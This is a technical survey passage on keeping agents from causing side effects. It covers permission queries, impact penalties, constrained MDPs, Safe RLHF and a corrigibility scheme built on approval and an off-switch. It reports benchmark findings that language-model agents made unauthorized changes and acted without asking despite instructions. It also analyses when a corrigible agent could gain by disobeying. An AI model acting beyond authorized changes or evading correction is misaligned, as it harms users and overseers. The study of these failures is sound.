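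In one of their examples, two routes share a feature. Suppose both routes open the same door, the first also moves box 1, and the second also moves box 2. The door is free with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.6. The robot asks fewer questions on average if it starts with the door than if it starts with a box. If the door is locked, the robot can stop after one question because neither route is possible. If the door is free, it asks about box 1, and about box 2 only if box 1 is locked. The expected number of questions is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7. The approach that seems natural, picking a route and asking first about the feature most likely to be free (a box), takes 2.24 questions on average.

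Zhang and colleagues keep two lists to find such questions without comparing every possible sequence. One contains the routes, {door, box 1} and {door, box 2}, each a set of features that must all be free. The other contains the blocking sets, {door} and {box 1, box 2}, each of which rules out every route if all its members are locked. A safe policy exists once every blocking set contains a free feature, and none exists once every route contains a locked one. The score for asking about a feature is the probability that it is free times the fraction of blocking sets that contain it, plus the probability that it is locked times the fraction of routes that contain it. For the door, this is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. For either box, it is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

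The score can mislead when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and each box with probability 0.1, the score still ranks the door first, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the boxes first would take an average of 2.09, because there is probably no safe route. A second heuristic, which estimates how many questions remain under each outcome, correctly puts the boxes first.

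Zhang and colleagues tested both heuristics on 6-by-6 grids with 5 walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both came close to the smallest possible average number of questions, and the second came slightly closer. Computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, but both heuristics were far faster. On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, where finding the optimum required too much computation, the second heuristic again did best.

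### What the permissions assume

Treating unknown features as locked protects only the features listed as state variables, so if the rug isn't one of them, the robot will never ask about it. Both papers also assume that the user understands the features as described and that the robot can observe them. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the methods apply to side effects that are deterministic and irreversible.

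The linear program fails if something other than the robot can change a feature. Suppose a cat dirties the carpet with probability 0.05 at each step. Over 10 steps, the carpet gets dirty with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40 whatever the robot does. Every policy, including standing still, then has some chance of entering a forbidden state, so the program has no solution. Chance in the robot's own actions causes a similar problem, because the program forbids a route on which the robot knocks over a vase once in a thousand trips just as it forbids one on which the robot always does. The 2020 paper suggests replacing the limit of zero with a positive limit on expected visits to unsafe states.

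Some permissions don't fit either "free" or "locked". For example, the user may let the robot open a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. Zhang and colleagues handle this case with another category, "revertible". A yes-or-no permission also works better for a carpet than for a delicate state such as a user's opinions, because it is hard to specify a reward for a delicate state and easy to harm it by deliberate action.

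The assumption most likely to cause harm is that permission to change one feature doesn't depend on the values of others. Suppose a house has an inner door and a front door, and the cat can escape only if both are open, in which case it does so with probability 0.3. The robot asks whether it may open the inner door, and the user, picturing the front door closed, says yes. The robot then asks about the front door, and the user, now picturing the inner door closed, says yes again. Both answers are sensible, but the robot now treats both doors as free to change and may open them together. Its model predicts no harm from this plan, although the true probability of harm is three times a limit of 0.1.

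The harm depends on both variables, as with the person on the wet floor, so separate permissions for each variable can't express it. A designer can add "both doors open" as a separate feature and have the robot ask about that. But ten features form 45 pairs, and some harm might occur only when three features change together.

The same problem arises with software agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task with a limit of one purchase. If each of two agents has its own allowance, they can buy two items without either exceeding its permission. A shared reservation, which the first purchase uses up, prevents this. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests for similar cases in business software, where the agent's last action looks harmless until one reconstructs the state it acts on. These cases were written to have this property, so they don't indicate how common it is.

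### Penalizing impact without a list of features

Another approach is to penalize the agent for changing what it could achieve later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, object that methods like Zhang's place an extra burden on the designer, who has to supply the features. Impact measures such as this penalty are meant to avoid that burden.

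Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a measure called attainable utility preservation. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action:

penalty = λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 0.8 and 0.6 if the robot waits. Breaking a vase reduces the first to 0 and doesn't affect the second. The average change is 0.4, so with λ = 2 the penalty is 0.8. This outweighs the 0.5 the robot would gain from a shortcut through the vase, without anyone having to mention the vase.

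Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal and counted damage to green cells as a side effect. In a task with randomly spawning cells, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty and earned 111% of its reward. In an easier task without the spawning cells, it caused 28% of the side effects and again earned more reward. The results were weaker on the other two tasks. In one, the agent still caused three quarters of the side effects, and in the other, it caused 63% of them and earned less reward. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

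Krakovna and colleagues instead add a reward for being able to reach possible future goals. On its own, this reward would give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. If someone is about to eat a plate of sushi, taking it away keeps future goals involving the sushi achievable. So they compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If the agent would need n steps to reach a goal and the imaginary agent would need n′, then in a deterministic world the goal is worth γ to the power of the larger number. A goal that is out of reach by default is therefore worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

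The tests used small grid worlds. The table gives the average number of interferences per run for the sushi world and the average number of side effects per run for the others. The reversibility method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
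| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, with a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding reversibility fails when the task itself requires an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin. Once the agent can no longer return to its starting state, further damage doesn't change the reward.

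It also matters what the agent's actions are compared with. In another example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. If its actions are instead compared with doing nothing from the start, when the door was closed, the agent has an incentive to close it.

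These methods don't need a list of permissions, but they still need a state description that includes whatever might be harmed. Saisubramanian and colleagues make this point about impact measures in general. If the model represents a clean rug and a dirty rug as the same state, dirtying the rug doesn't change which states the agent can reach, so the penalty is zero.

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, add that the agent has to learn the quantities in the penalty before the penalty can work, so the penalty gives no protection when the agent first encounters the real world. They also object that the measures don't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Zhang's method does better on both counts if the model is correct and the user is honest. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments, because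 real ones can't be fully observed. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant can take away a bystander's influence over events while every state remains reachable by other means. Measures based on reachability miss this harm.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the difficulty of choosing λ by adjusting the strength of the penalty while the agent runs, with guarantees on the rate of violations. It also allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values. This improves on a hand-picked λ, but someone still has to find a scoring function that reflects the harm.

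### Learning from feedback, and agents that don't ask

If nobody can list the side effects in advance, the agent may learn about them from people's feedback. In the rug problem, Saisubramanian and colleagues train a model to predict a penalty from feedback, then plan again with the task as the first priority and a limit on how much reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. On 15-by-15 grids, correcting the robot's actions as it worked required the least feedback, but somebody had to watch constantly. Asking for approval of randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after about 500 answers. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about states the demonstrator never visited. The robot could learn to avoid rugs in these experiments only because the state included the type of surface under it. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*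 (2024) presents a method that also chooses which states to ask about and what form of feedback to request, based on the expected information and the effort involved.

Language-model agents now face the same decision when they work with someone's email or files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models, which newer ones have since replaced, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and any other change counts as a violation, a rule much like Zhang's. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. On ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, even though they were instructed to ask.

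Violations also occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This figure is somewhat misleading because it includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal to check and automatically count as successes. Without them, it is 4.1%. Violations were about twice as common when the item was part of a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when it stood alone or only involved outside recipients. This fits the idea that linked variables make side effects more likely, but it doesn't prove that the links were the cause. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for the same kind of failure, since they can finish a job while deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls.

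Training an agent to avoid known side effects doesn't necessarily teach it to ask about unclear ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trains small models on examples of actions they shouldn't take. On new tasks with an ambiguous contact, none of the trained versions learned to ask which person the user meant.

A system outside the model can instead make the agent ask. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) checks each change before the agent makes it and requests any missing permission. It displays the action's consequences, and the user approves that exact action for a single use. In the house with the cat, the second question would then be about opening the front door while the inner door is open, provided that the display included the inner door. This approach requires more questions than Zhang's permissions, which last for the whole task.

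More questions help only if people answer them well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 of the group's 245 excessive actions, 133 of them after a participant approved them when asked. People might be more careful with their own money and files than in a simulation, but a planner that treats every "yes" as proof that it may change a feature will act on mistaken approvals like these.

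## Combining reward and safety: penalties, budgets and priorities

Once people have settled which changes count as harm, the designer has a reward function and a cost function, and the agent has to act on both. In some problems the agent can handle the two separately, but in most the designer has to choose a rule for trading reward against harm, even if the safety variables are few and easy to find.

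### When a problem splits completely

Suppose an agent runs two machines in different rooms. The first does the task and gives a reward of 10 when it runs fast and 6 when it runs slowly. The second has no effect on the task, but it scores −8 for safety when it runs fast and −1 when it runs slowly. The agent should run the first machine fast and the second slowly, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9. It can choose each machine's speed without considering the other machine.

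A problem splits in this way if it meets four conditions:

1. The state variables divide into a task set u and a safety set v.
2. Each action divides into a task part a₁ and a safety part a₂, and the agent can combine any a₁ with any a₂.
3. The next value of u depends only on u and a₁, and the next value of v depends only on v and a₂.
4. The agent maximizes a sum, R(u, a₁) − C(v, a₂).

The best achievable total is then V(u, v) = V₁(u) + V₂(v), where V₁ and V₂ are the best totals for the two halves solved separately. At the last step, the best a₁ depends only on u and the best a₂ only on v, so the agent can choose them independently. One step earlier, the expected future value is the average of V₁ plus the average of V₂, and each part of the action affects only one of these averages. The same argument therefore applies at that step and at every step before it.

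Now suppose there is only one machine, and its speed determines both scores.

| Speed | Task | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Slow | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The best task score is still 10 and the best safety score is still −1, but no speed gives both, so the highest total the agent can get is 5 rather than 9. In general, the sum of two separate maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, and they are equal only if some action is best for both. An agent that adds up separately optimized values may therefore overestimate the total it can get, but it will never underestimate it.

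The six-state example fails the second condition in the same way.

### Learning the two values separately

An agent can learn about reward and safety separately even though both depend on the same action, as long as the two learners assume the same future actions. Q-decomposition, a method from 2003, gives each function its own learner. Each learner estimates Q-values, which are the expected totals from taking an action now and then continuing to act. A central arbitrator adds the estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

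The result depends on how the learners estimate the value of later steps. The Q-learning algorithm calculates each learner's estimates as if the agent will go on to take the actions that score highest for that learner, whereas the Sarsa algorithm uses the action that the arbitrator actually picks.

Suppose the agent first chooses between using the machine and doing the job by hand, which is worth 7 in total. Under Q-learning, the task learner values the machine at 10, based on running it fast, and the safety learner values it at −1, based on running it slowly. The sum is 9, so the agent goes to the machine. Once there, the arbitrator correctly chooses slow over fast, and the agent gets 5. Under Sarsa, both learners' values are based on running the machine slowly, as the arbitrator will choose to do. The values are 6 and −1, which sum to 5, so the agent does the job by hand.

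Each learner may also need fewer variables than the whole problem has, which is attractive for safety. But a Sarsa learner estimates the cost of a particular policy, and a policy can use task-only variables. In the six-state example, the expected cost of always taking the rewarded action depends on the probability that y = 0, which the safety model doesn't contain. (An agent that hasn't learned it yet is the case that AlwaysSafe is designed for.)

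### Four rules for combining them

Let R and C be the total reward and total cost of a run. The main options are as follows.

| Rule | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | Maximize E[R] − w E[C] | One unit of cost is always worth w units of reward |
| Expected-cost budget | Maximize E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ budget | Only the average cost across runs matters |
| Limit on the probability of harm | Maximize E[R], subject to P(any harm during the run) ≤ δ | All harms are equally bad, and a second is no worse than the first |
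| Strict priority with slack | Find the best value of the first objective, then optimize the second while the first stays within the slack of its best value | One objective outranks the other, apart from the slack |

The penalty is the easiest to plan with because it leaves an ordinary MDP. A policy can satisfy the budget but violate the probability limit, or the reverse. Suppose one policy causes a single spill in 8% of runs, and another causes 20 spills in 1% of runs. They average 0.08 and 0.2 spills per run, so a budget of 0.1 permits only the first, while a 5% limit on the probability of any spill permits only the second.

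A designer can turn a probability limit into a budget by adding a yes-or-no variable that records whether harm has happened, and assigning a cost of 1 only the first time it does. The expected total cost then equals the probability of harm. The new variable is a safety variable, so it can double the size of the safety model. If the limit is on the probability of more than three spills, the state has to count them, and a counter with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3" multiplies the number of states by five.

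A budget also gives a rough limit on the probability of large harms. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that

P(C ≥ c) ≤ E[C] / c

so a budget of 0.1 means that a total cost of 10 or more has a probability of at most 1%. If some costs are negative, this guarantee disappears.

### The six-state example solved

In the six-state example, the agent's only real decision is at x = 1. Let q₀ be the probability that it takes action a there when y = 0, and q₁ the probability that it takes a when y = 1. Then

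E[R] = 0.9q₀ + 0.1(1 − q₁)

E[C] = 0.9q₀ + 0.1q₁

Setting q₁ = 0 increases the reward and lowers the cost, so the agent should always take b when y = 1. The budget then requires 0.9q₀ ≤ 0.1, so the best policy takes a with probability 1/9 when y = 0. Its reward is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 = 0.20, and it uses the whole budget. Simão and colleagues derive the general rule of taking a with probability budget / p, where p is the probability that y = 0.

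No penalty weight singles out this policy. With weight w, taking a when y = 0 is worth 1 − w, and taking b is worth 0. If w is below 1, the agent always takes a, and its expected cost is 0.9, nine times the budget. If w is above 1, it never takes a, and its expected cost is 0. If w is exactly 1, every value of q₀ gives the same score, so 1/9 is no better than 1. A designer tuning the weight by trial and error would therefore see the expected cost jump from 0.9 to 0.

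The slack rule can put either objective first, so it gives two more sets of results.

| Rule | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Penalty weight 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Task first, slack of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Safety first, no slack | 0.1 | 0 |
| Safety first, slack of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A 10% limit on the probability of harm gives the same policy as the budget, because harm can happen at most once per run.

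### What an expected-cost budget permits in a single run

The 0.20 policy deliberately harms someone in one run out of ten, since the agent knows when it takes a that the cost will be 1. Under the budget, a harm that the agent chose by a random draw counts the same as an accident that it couldn't foresee.

Limiting only the average cost also lets the agent cause frequent harm in dangerous situations, as long as safe ones keep the average low. Suppose y = 0 had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. By Simão's rule, the agent would then take action a with probability 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 when y = 0. It would cause harm every time y = 0, yet its expected cost would still exactly equal the budget. If y recorded which of ten customers the agent was serving, the customer with y = 0 would be harmed on every visit.

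A designer can prevent this by limiting the expected cost separately in each situation. In the original example, the limit is q₀ ≤ 0.1 and the agent earns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, so the stricter rule lowers the reward by only 0.01. In the version where y = 0 is rarer, the reward drops from 1 to 0.91.

An agent that replans during a run also has to track its remaining budget. If it resets the budget to 0.1 at every step, the total expected cost over ten steps can reach 1.

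### Putting the task first or safety first

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein put the task first in their work on the rug problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it as a lexicographic ordering, meaning that the second objective counts only among policies that do well enough on the first. If R* is the best expected reward and N is the total side-effect penalty that the agent has learned from feedback, the agent solves

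minimum of E[N], subject to E[R] ≥ R* − slack

The route around the rug is two steps longer than the route over it. With a reward of −1 per step, the robot avoids the rug only if the slack is at least 2. If the slack is 1, it dirties the rug, however much the owner dislikes that.

This ordering is useful when some side effect is unavoidable. If every road to the destination has puddles, a rule against splashing anyone leaves a self-driving car with no plan. Under the task-first rule, the car still reaches its destination and uses the slack to take a road with fewer puddles or to slow down. The designer can also set the limit in units of the task, such as minutes of delay, which people may find easier than choosing a penalty for each splash.

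But the approach doesn't limit the harm itself, which Saisubramanian and colleagues say makes it unsuitable for safety-critical side effects. In the six-state example, a slack of 0.1 leads to an expected cost of 0.8.

The reverse order is right when the harm is severe or permanent, when a better result wouldn't justify more of it, and when the agent has a safe alternative such as stopping. If C* is the lowest achievable expected cost, the agent solves

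maximum of E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ C* + slack

This safety-first rule is a constrained MDP with a budget of C* + slack. Unlike a constrained MDP with a fixed budget, it always has a solution, which isn't necessarily an advantage. Suppose every way of doing a job has at least a 30% chance of a serious accident. With a fixed limit of 10%, the problem has no solution, so the designer learns that the robot shouldn't do the job. Under the safety-first rule, the robot does the job in the least dangerous way, unless refusing is one of its actions.

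The slack matters here too. Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 with an accident probability of 0.0010, and another earns 100 with a probability of 0.0011. With no slack, the agent gives up 99 units of reward to avoid an extra 0.0001 of accident probability, which is probably smaller than the error in its model. With a slack of 0.0005, it takes the second route.

### Separate reward and cost models for language models

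Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with high predicted reward. If people judge helpfulness and harm together, the predicted reward includes a penalty for harm whose weight is implicit in their judgments.

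In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also label each response safe or unsafe. A response to a question about how to become a killer can rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness, in both cases because it is complete. The annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

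The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The safety rankings and labels train a cost model, which gives unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. Dai and colleagues would ideally require a cost of at most 0 for every response, but they consider that difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limit the average instead:

maximum of E[R], subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

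where d is an adjustable margin. To solve this, they subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ during training. It goes up when the average cost is too high and down when the limit is met.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small and now very old model. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. They also compared the first round with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adjusted λ.

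This splits the functions but not the state. The reward model and the cost model read the same prompt and response, and nobody has a list of safety variables that would let the cost model ignore part of the text. They also share the action, since every word of the response can affect both scores. So there is no small safety model to check by hand, and the budget is only as reliable as the learned cost model. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used to compare all their models correctly labeled 85.83% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

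#### When safe responses pay for unsafe ones

Because safe responses have negative costs, they can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model is within a limit of 0 even though half of its responses are unsafe. One extremely cautious response can even offset several harmful ones. The budget in the six-state example also lets safe cases offset unsafe ones, but to a lesser degree, because a safe run there can only contribute a zero.

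Peng and colleagues also found this in training, where one of their starting models had an average cost below the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made it no safer. They therefore replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe response counts as 0 however cautious it is. This raises the average in the example to 2.5, which is above the limit. Training with this rule reduced the number of unsafe responses. In theory, the rule amounts to requiring every response to be safe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model may be impossible, but in practice they get close for most prompts.

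Later work changes different parts of the method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted λ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) provides a probabilistic guarantee that the true average cost is within the limit, because a trained model could exceed the limit if its developers estimated that average from a limited sample. Being 95% confident that the average cost is within the limit doesn't mean that a given response has a 95% chance of being harmless.

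Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, limit the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of a model's responses from lowest to highest, do the same for the model before this stage of training, and compare the two lists at each position. Ideally, the new model has a lower cost at every position, including among the worst responses. In practice, they add up the improvements at the positions where the new model is better and require the total to reach a threshold κ, which was 10 in their experiments.

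The flaw in this practical version is that positions where the new model is worse don't reduce the total. Suppose the old model's responses all have a cost of 0, while half of the new model's have a cost of −30 and half have a cost of 5. The improvement is 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the new model passes, although half of its responses are worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if there are no such positions. Giving weight only to the worst half of responses solves the problem in this case, since the improvement there is 0.

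The experiments fit this. The cost model classified 93% of responses as safe under Safe RLHF, compared with 92% under equal weights. Weighting only the worst responses raised this to 97%, with some loss of helpfulness. Weighting a single percentile of cost gave 88%, with large differences between training runs. This last version is the closest to a limit on the probability of harm, since requiring the cost at the 95th percentile to be at most 0 means that no more than 5% of responses are unsafe.

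#### Why one weight can be enough here

The six-state example suggests that a fixed weight can't meet a budget, but language-model training normally has an extra term that changes this. It subtracts β times a measure of how far the trained model has moved from a reference model, usually the model before training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that the best policy for a given λ then has a simple form:

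probability of a response ∝ its probability under the reference model × exp((r − λc) / β)

where r and c are the response's reward and cost. As λ increases, the expected cost falls smoothly instead of jumping, so a binary search finds the weight that meets the budget.

We can apply this to the six-state example by treating y as the prompt and the choice between a and b as the response. Suppose the reference model picks each action half the time and β = 0.1. The expected cost is 0.45 with λ = 1, 0.24 with λ = 1.1, and 0.04 with λ = 1.3. With λ at about 1.21, the agent takes a with probability 1/9 when y = 0, the policy that no weight could single out before. So the weak results for fixed weights in the Safe RLHF experiments may partly reflect the choice of weights, since none of the seven was fitted to the budget.

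The result requires that some policy have an expected cost strictly below the budget. It also requires the prompts used to find λ to resemble those that users will send. If y = 0 in only half of the calibration prompts, the search yields a λ at which the agent takes a with probability 0.2 when y = 0. In users' prompts, y = 0 nine times out of ten, so the expected cost in use is 0.18.

Chittepu and colleagues use the weight without retraining the language model. They generate several responses and keep the one with the highest r − λc. This worked better than the other methods they tried without retraining, and nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. They describe using the weight to guide each word choice as a heuristic, because the formula applies to complete responses.

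The Safe RLHF objective remains a standard test case. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new training algorithm on it, using the reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team released.

### Strict priority as a weighted sum

A large enough penalty weight has the same effect as strict priority if the reward is bounded. In the six-state example, any weight above 1 will do. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds on this idea to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The agent's utility has five parts, from most to least important:

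1. U₁: waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. U₂: keeping the off switch usable
3. U₃: telling the truth
4. U₄: having little impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the agent's beliefs
5. U₅: doing the task

In the one-step version, the agent can act immediately, wait for a reply or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 on the first part, and the other two options score −1. The agent maximizes α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, where the weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

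α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / c)α₅

Here B is the largest possible size of the task utility, and c (at most 1) is an amount of impact that must outweigh any gain on the task.

For example, with B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. An agent that acts without waiting loses 2 × 10 = 20 on the first part. It could gain at most 19 elsewhere (2 × 6 = 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task), so it waits. This priority depends on the bound on the task utility. If the task utility could reach 3 instead of 1, the possible gain would be 12 + 5 + 6 = 23, more than the loss of 20, and the agent could do better by disobeying.

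Nayebi contrasts this design with RLHF, which merges every norm into one learned score. Nayebi's agent also maximizes a single score, but its designers specify the parts separately and fix their weights. They can therefore check whether the task part could ever outweigh a safety part, which they couldn't do with a single learned score.

Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, and guarantees a benefit only if the person stops the agent whenever stopping has the higher expected value. Yan's participants did not meet that condition, because they approved many excessive actions when asked.

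The guarantee also weakens if the agent has to learn the five parts. Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure (acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact) by

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where the Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions, with each condition doubled or rescaled to match the utilities. In the example above, they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first factor is 3.2. With perfect planning and a model error of 0.01, the bound is about 13%. With an error of 0.1, on a total score that runs from −29 to 17, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

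The extension to many steps has a more serious limitation. An agent that looks ahead might break a rule now to score better on all five parts later. To exclude this, Nayebi's theorem requires every margin to exceed

2γ / (1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

where γ is the discount factor. The third margin is cα₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄. The sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ / (1 − γ) < 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9.

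With the weights in the example, γ has to be below 0.009, and no choice of weights raises this limit above 1/9. Even at 1/9, a consequence three steps away counts for less than 1/700 as much as an immediate one, so the theorem covers only agents that barely plan ahead. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1, but the theorem still wouldn't apply, because larger safety weights also increase what the agent can gain later by breaking a rule now.

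## Learning the task when only the safety dynamics are known

The calculations for the six-state example have so far assumed that the agent knows that y = 0 has a probability of 0.9. A new agent doesn't know this, and the safety model doesn't include it because y is a task-only variable. Simão and colleagues designed the AlwaysSafe algorithm for this case. It starts with the safety model and learns the rewards and the remaining dynamics while doing the job, with the aim of staying within the budget in every run, including the first.

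### Why optimism exceeds the budget

Learning algorithms often explore by being optimistic. The agent estimates each unknown probability and reward from experience, with a range around each estimate that narrows as data comes in. It then plans as if the most favorable values in these ranges were true. Following the plan either works well or produces data that corrects those values.

OptCMDP (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) applies this idea to constrained MDPs. It needs no prior knowledge, so it has to be optimistic about costs as well as rewards. The total amount by which it exceeds the budget during training has a proven limit, but that limit isn't zero.

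Knowing the costs exactly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent knows every reward and cost in the six-state example, and its estimate of 0.9 for the probability that y = 0 is correct but has a margin of error of 0.1. The agent then knows only that the probability is between 0.8 and 1. An optimistic agent assumes 0.8, because it can earn a reward at no cost when y = 1. It follows the rule of taking a with probability budget / p when y = 0, which gives 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. But y is 0 in nine runs out of ten, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which is over the budget of 0.1.

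### One linear program for two models

AlwaysSafe stays optimistic about the task but calculates costs in the safety model. Its linear program tracks the agent in both models at once. Let f_t(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and let g_t(m, a) be the same probability for a merged state m of the safety model. The program chooses f and g to achieve

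maximum of Σ f_t(s, a) × (estimated reward + its margin of error), subject to

f follows the starting probabilities and some transition probabilities within the learned ranges

g_t(m, a) = Σ f_t(s, a), where the sum runs over the states s that φ maps to m

Σ g_t(m, a) = Σ P(m | m′, a′) g_{t−1}(m′, a′), where the left sum runs over a and the right sum over m′ and a′

Σ g_t(m, a) C(m, a) ≤ budget, where the sum runs over all steps, merged states and actions

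The P and C in the last two constraints come from the safety model, so they are exact. The program also chooses transition probabilities, and to stay linear it uses a separate variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state. For the 400-state office robot with four actions and 20 steps, it would need 20 × 400 × 4 × 400 = 12.8 million of these variables, unless the agent knew in advance that most transitions were impossible.

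Each solution gives two policies. The full policy takes action a in state s with probability f_t(s, a) / Σ f_t(s, a′), so it can depend on every variable. The cautious policy uses g_t(φ(s), a) / Σ g_t(φ(s), a′), so it depends only on the safety variables.

In the six-state example, the program uses the whole budget on a at x = 1, so the cautious policy takes a with probability 0.1 whatever the value of y. Its expected cost is 0.1 however often y = 0 occurs. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, below the optimum of 0.20, because it sometimes takes a when y = 1, where a has a cost and gives no reward.

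The full policy is the unsafe one from before, which takes a with probability 0.125 when y = 0. The budget constraint doesn't rule it out, because its expected cost is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 under the transition probabilities in the program's solution.

### Testing the full policy and tightening the budget

Before using the full policy, AlwaysSafe runs a second linear program that holds the policy fixed and finds its highest expected cost under any transition probabilities within the learned ranges. In the example, the worst case is that y is always 0, which gives an expected cost of 0.125. The policy fails this check, so in the simplest version of the algorithm the agent uses the cautious policy for that run and tries again when it has more data.

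More data may not be enough, though, because the best policy often uses the whole budget, and its worst-case cost then stays above the budget until the range shrinks to a single value. Even if the agent narrows the range to 0.88–0.92, the worst-case cost is 0.92 × 0.1 / 0.88 ≈ 0.105.

Another version of AlwaysSafe therefore plans with a smaller budget, β × budget, but still tests the result against the original one. It starts with β = 1 and after each failed test sets

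β ← β − α × (worst-case cost − budget) / budget

where α is a step size. The search ends when a full policy passes the test. If β gets so low that no policy can meet the smaller budget, the agent uses the cautious policy.

With a range of 0.8 to 1 and α = 0.5, β goes from 1 to 0.875 to 0.828 and approaches 0.8. At β = 0.8, the agent takes a with probability 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1 when y = 0 and never when y = 1. The worst-case cost is 0.1, the true expected cost is 0.09, and the reward is 0.19. Because β never reaches 0.8, a program has to allow a tiny excess or take bigger steps. A step size of 1 moves β straight to 0.75, which passes but gives a reward of only about 0.184.

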